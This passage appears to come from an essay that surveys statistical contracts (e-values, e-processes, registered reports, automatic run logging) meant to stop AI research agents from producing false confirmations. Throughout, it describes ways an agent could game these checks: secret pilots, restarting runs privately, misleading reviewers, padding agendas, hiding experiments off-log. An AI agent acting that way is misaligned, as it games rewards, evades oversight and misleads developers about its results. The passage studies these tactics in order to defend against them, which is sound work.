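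The guarantee holds only if the chosen formula is an e-value. *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) considers a formula that depends on how noisy the agent says its measurements are. An agent that understates the noise makes ordinary fluctuations look like strong evidence. If it reports half the true standard deviation and claims an effect equal to that reported value, a single measurement pays about 4.5 times the entry cost on average, even when there is no effect. An agent with a real effect can also exaggerate it, because under a common kind of e-value, claiming a larger effect in advance raises the expected reward. Ramdas constructs contracts that make honest reports the most profitable, assuming that someone can verify the experiment and nobody manipulates the data.

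The guarantee also concerns agents that know their hypothesis is false, but most agents don't know whether theirs is. In the example with the $100 million prize, a company will run the trial if its chance of approval is at least 10%. With 80% power, this requires only a 6.7% chance that the drug works. If every company's drug had that chance of working, 47% of the approved drugs would be ineffective, even though the contract deters any company that is certain its drug doesn't work. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) uses this reasoning to derive a general limit on false discoveries. Agents take part only if they think success is likely enough to be worthwhile, which limits how probable they can consider the null hypothesis. Companies that dislike risk need better odds before they take part, so their participation is stronger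 evidence that the drug works.

A developer can accidentally make agents risk-seeking instead. If it runs 100 copies of an agent and keeps only the one that earns most, failing badly is no worse for a copy than narrowly missing first place. Suppose every copy tests a false hypothesis under a contract with a 1% chance of paying 100 times the entry cost. Each copy breaks even on average, but there is a 63% chance that at least one wins and the developer keeps a winner.

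As with deposits, the entry cost restrains the agent only if the developer subtracts it from the training reward.

### Agents that stop when they like

So far the agent has collected a fixed amount of data, but agents often prefer to check the results as they come in and stop when the results look good. With p-values, this is a well-known way to get false confirmations. If an agent runs a two-sided test at the 5% level after each tenth of the data and stops at the first significant result, its false positive rate rises to about 19%.

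*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the contract to agents that can stop whenever they choose. It uses an e-process, a running measure of evidence that is a valid e-value whenever the agent stops. The number in our example is an e-process. If the methods are equally good, the next pair multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, so the agent's expected payout is the same whether it stops or continues. An agent that stops after three straight wins collects $253, but on average, losses on attempts that start badly cancel the gain.

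Under a deferred schedule, the agent receives C times the current value when it stops. Chugg and colleagues prove that such a contract keeps false hypotheses unprofitable if and only if the reward divided by C is an e-process.

Some agents need money before they finish, and the developer can't recover a payment once it is spent. The developer can pay for milestones, with a payment of r when the evidence first reaches a level a. If the null hypothesis holds, the chance that the evidence ever reaches that level is at most 1/a, so the payment costs at most r/a on average. The contract is safe if these average costs add up to no more than C across all milestones. The developer can't just pay for the highest value reached so far, because that value averages 1.25 after only two pairs even when the methods are equally good.

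If entry costs $75, the developer might pay $120 when the evidence reaches 2, $30 when it reaches 4 and $60 when it reaches 8. The expected payout for a false hypothesis is then at most 120/2 + 30/4 + 60/8 = $75. Payments of $15, $30 and $480 at the same levels have the same $75 limit but reserve most of the reward for strong evidence.

In this version the agent pays once, and the contract charges nothing for further data. That suits a project with high initial costs better than one in which every training run costs money. Bates and colleagues also have a version in which the agent pays for each stage, but the number of stages must be fixed in advance.

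Stopping early is safe only if the developer sees every pair, starting with the first. Otherwise, an agent could pay once, start the experiment ten times in private and submit the sequence that began best. Under the contract, this would count as one lucky run, so the contract still needs seeds from a beacon or some other record of where the data began.

### How the threshold changes who takes part

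A threshold strict enough to keep out false hypotheses can also keep out true ones. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models a company that knows how effective its product is and decides whether to seek approval and how much data to collect. For any threshold, companies seek approval only if their product's effectiveness is above a certain level, and loosening the threshold lowers that level.

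At the critical threshold, a company whose product is exactly as good as the existing one breaks even. If the regulator sets a stricter threshold, no inferior product enters the market, but some superior products with modest revenue stay out. If the regulator sets a looser one, every superior product enters, along with some inferior ones. A stricter threshold has no advantage over the critical one, so the best choice is the critical threshold or a looser one.

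A product no better than the existing one passes with a probability equal to the threshold, so the critical threshold is roughly the cost of seeking approval divided by the revenue. Hossain and colleagues estimate it for three classes of drug from public data. For cancer drugs, they estimate a median fixed cost of $648 million and revenue from $1.5 billion to $50 billion. A cancer drug that would earn about $5 billion has a critical threshold between 0.1 and 0.2. In each class, the customary 0.05 is appropriate for a drug with roughly the median revenue. They conclude that 0.05 may discourage companies from developing effective drugs that would earn little, such as treatments for rare diseases.

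The match with 0.05 is suggestive at best, partly because these estimates depend heavily on which costs count. The $648 million includes research and development, much of which a company has already paid for when it decides whether to run the final trials. Counting only the $50 million that Bates and colleagues assume for those trials, the $5 billion drug would break even at a threshold of 0.01. The model also treats approval as a single test, whereas the FDA usually expects two successful trials.

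The same problem arises when a developer sets one threshold for all of an agent's work. Suppose the developer chooses 0.0075 because of the $10,000 prizes. At a threshold of 0.05, a replication that costs $75 and earns $120 if it succeeds would detect a true effect 80% of the time, for an expected profit of $21. At 0.0075, it detects the effect only 52% of the time and loses about $12 on average, so the agent will drop it. The developer gains nothing from the stricter threshold here, because even at 0.05 an experiment with no true effect has only a 5% chance of earning $120, which isn't worth $75.

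The threshold should therefore depend on the reward, but deterrence isn't the only consideration. If the reward were $120, a threshold of 0.6 would be enough to stop an agent from testing a claim it knew to be false. But false claims would pass that test 60% of the time, so readers would learn almost nothing from it, and a developer would still want a threshold of 0.05.

### True claims that nobody needed to test

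A contract that pays for evidence pays the most when the claim is already obvious. If the agent compares A with a model that answers at random, A will win all ten pairs, and the agent will collect $4,325 after paying $75. The contract is working as designed, because the claim is true and the evidence for it is very strong.

Drug companies have less opportunity to do this. Under Bates and colleagues' contract, a company's licence lets it earn up to C × e in the market, but a drug that nobody wants will earn little even if that limit is high. A research agent has no customers, so someone else has to decide what an answer is worth and cap the reward at that value.

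The contract also doesn't affect tests that the agent never enters. An agent that suspects A does badly on larger models can decline that experiment without penalty and still collect rewards for experiments on small models. The contract doesn't prevent weak baselines either, because A really does beat a badly tuned B.

### Rewarding surprise

One remedy for trivial claims is to reward results that other people didn't expect. Before the experiment, an outside panel reads the plan and gives a probability f that the program will return "confirmed". The agent gives its own probability q. The agent receives a score of log₂(q/f) if the verdict is "confirmed", and log₂((1 − q)/(1 − f)) otherwise. This is the agent's score under the logarithmic scoring rule described earlier, minus the panel's score.

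An agent that agrees with the panel earns nothing. If the panel gives a result a 99% chance and the agent correctly gives it 99.9%, the agent earns 0.01 bits on average. If the panel gives it 50% and the agent correctly gives it 90%, the agent earns 0.53 bits. It would earn just as much for correctly giving it 10%, so the chance of an unwelcome verdict is no reason for it to avoid a test.

The panel has to forecast whether the experiment will confirm the claim, rather than whether the claim is true. Suppose a claim has a 1% chance of being true. An experiment with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate will confirm it about 5.8% of the time, and 86% of those confirmations will be false. If the developer calculated the reward from the 1%, it would reward false confirmations too heavily.

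The agent can still influence the gap between its own forecast and the panel's. It can run a secret pilot, which makes its forecast look more insightful than it is, or describe its plan in a way that misleads the panel. It can also specialise in obscure questions on which the panel has no opinion. Giving the panel the agent's full logs would make pilots harder to hide, and capping the value of each question would make obscure ones less attractive.

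The available evidence comes from searching for hypotheses, not from training agents. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) guides its search by "Bayesian surprise", which measures how much a language model's belief in a hypothesis changes once the result is added to its input. Hypotheses found this way surprised human experts more often than those found by asking a model whether a hypothesis was interesting or useful. This suggests that a model's surprise can stand in for an expert's. However, an agent that was trained on this reward and also supplied the initial belief could increase its reward by claiming to doubt things it already knew.

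*Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) instead proposes offering agents a menu of contracts. Each contract has its own threshold, reward and entry cost, and the agent's choice reveals how likely it privately thinks its proposal is to be sound. This would help a developer decide how strictly to test a claim, but it wouldn't show whether the claim was trivial, because that depends on what everyone else believed.

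### Reviewing the design before the results exist

A reviewer can reject a trivial claim or a weak baseline. Under the Registered Reports model, which Chambers proposed in 2013, researchers send a journal their plan, and reviewers can ask for changes. If the journal provisionally accepts the plan, the researchers run the study, and the journal publishes it whatever the result. A developer could similarly reward its agent when a reviewer approves the design, provided that the agent then carries it out, so that the agent would gain nothing from a favourable result.

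In our example, a reviewer might ask the agent to spend as much effort tuning B as A, add a larger model, and replace GSM8K with several test sets. These changes are easy to make before the experiment but may be impossible afterwards.

The agent would instead have an incentive to please the reviewer. It still chooses which designs to propose, and it may know from pilots that even the improved design favours A. A reviewer who hasn't seen those pilots can't detect that bias. If the reviewer is a language model, the agent can submit thousands of drafts and learn which phrases get approved.

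Maziarz considers Registered Reports better than ordinary preregistration at preventing researchers from hiding null results. He cites Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, who compared Registered Reports with the standard psychology literature and found an excess of positive results in the standard literature. Some of the difference may come from the questions studied rather than the format, because the format encourages replications and researchers may choose it for ideas they consider risky. Maziarz also quotes the philosopher Choi, who calls the evidence for Registered Reports more promising than the evidence for preregistration but expects the dispute to continue.

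### Assigned experiments and declared agendas

The agent can't choose the test if someone else assigns the experiment. A developer can name the two methods, the models and the test sets, and reward the agent for answering accurately. But the agent may know better than the developer which hypotheses are promising, which is why Kasy and Spiess let the analyst write the plan. A compromise is to let the agent state the claim and have someone else choose the test. If the agent claims that A improves mathematical reasoning, the tester can choose any test of mathematical reasoning, and would naturally look for one that A might fail.

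The agent can respond by narrowing its claims until only favourable tests remain. Readers would at least notice, since "A improves GSM8K scores in models below one billion parameters" is plainly a narrow claim.

A random draw doesn't require a well-informed tester. The agent publishes and commits to an agenda, a complete list of the settings its claim covers, and a beacon value then selects which settings the agent must run. Suppose the agenda combines twenty test sets with five model sizes, for 100 settings, and A is better in 30 of them. An agent that chose its own ten settings could show A winning every time. If the beacon chooses the ten, A wins three on average, and it wins a majority about 4% of the time.

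The agent still writes the list. It could leave out the larger models, or raise A's share from 30% to 77% by adding 200 minor variations of the settings that favour A. A standard list written by someone without a stake in the answer would prevent this, but it can become outdated, and an agent that knows the list in advance can tune A to it.

If runs take few resources, the agent can run every experiment on its agenda. Maziarz mentions Harder's proposal that researchers do this for experiments in general, collecting data under every reasonable design instead of one. Vaccaro's anchoring study shows that this is feasible when the subjects are language models. No published experiment appears to have tested how an agent would write its agenda if its reward depended on the outcome.

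### Registering every run

A developer can stop an agent from leaving inconvenient experiments unregistered by registering every run automatically. The agent can start a run only through a system that logs the code, settings and time before allocating any computing power. If the agent ran forty comparisons on larger models, found that its method lost most of them, and then committed to a plan for small models, the log would include all forty.

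The law already requires registration for many clinical trials, and Kaplan and Irvin found an encouraging fall in positive results after registration became mandatory. But compulsory registration doesn't guarantee useful records. According to Maziarz, the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov at first collected the treatment and the criteria for admitting patients, but not the main outcome or the analysis. An agent's log can be far more detailed because software writes it.

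The agent could still present a comparison as debugging, or end a run early when the scores look bad. The log records both, so a reader who checks it can find them. Runs on another company's computers are harder to detect, and so are experiments small enough to fit inside an ordinary step of the agent's work.

A log also can't record a test that the agent never ran. If published papers already suggest that A fails on larger models, the agent can avoid testing those models without running a pilot first. A reader will notice the omission only by comparing the log with a list of the tests needed to support the claim.
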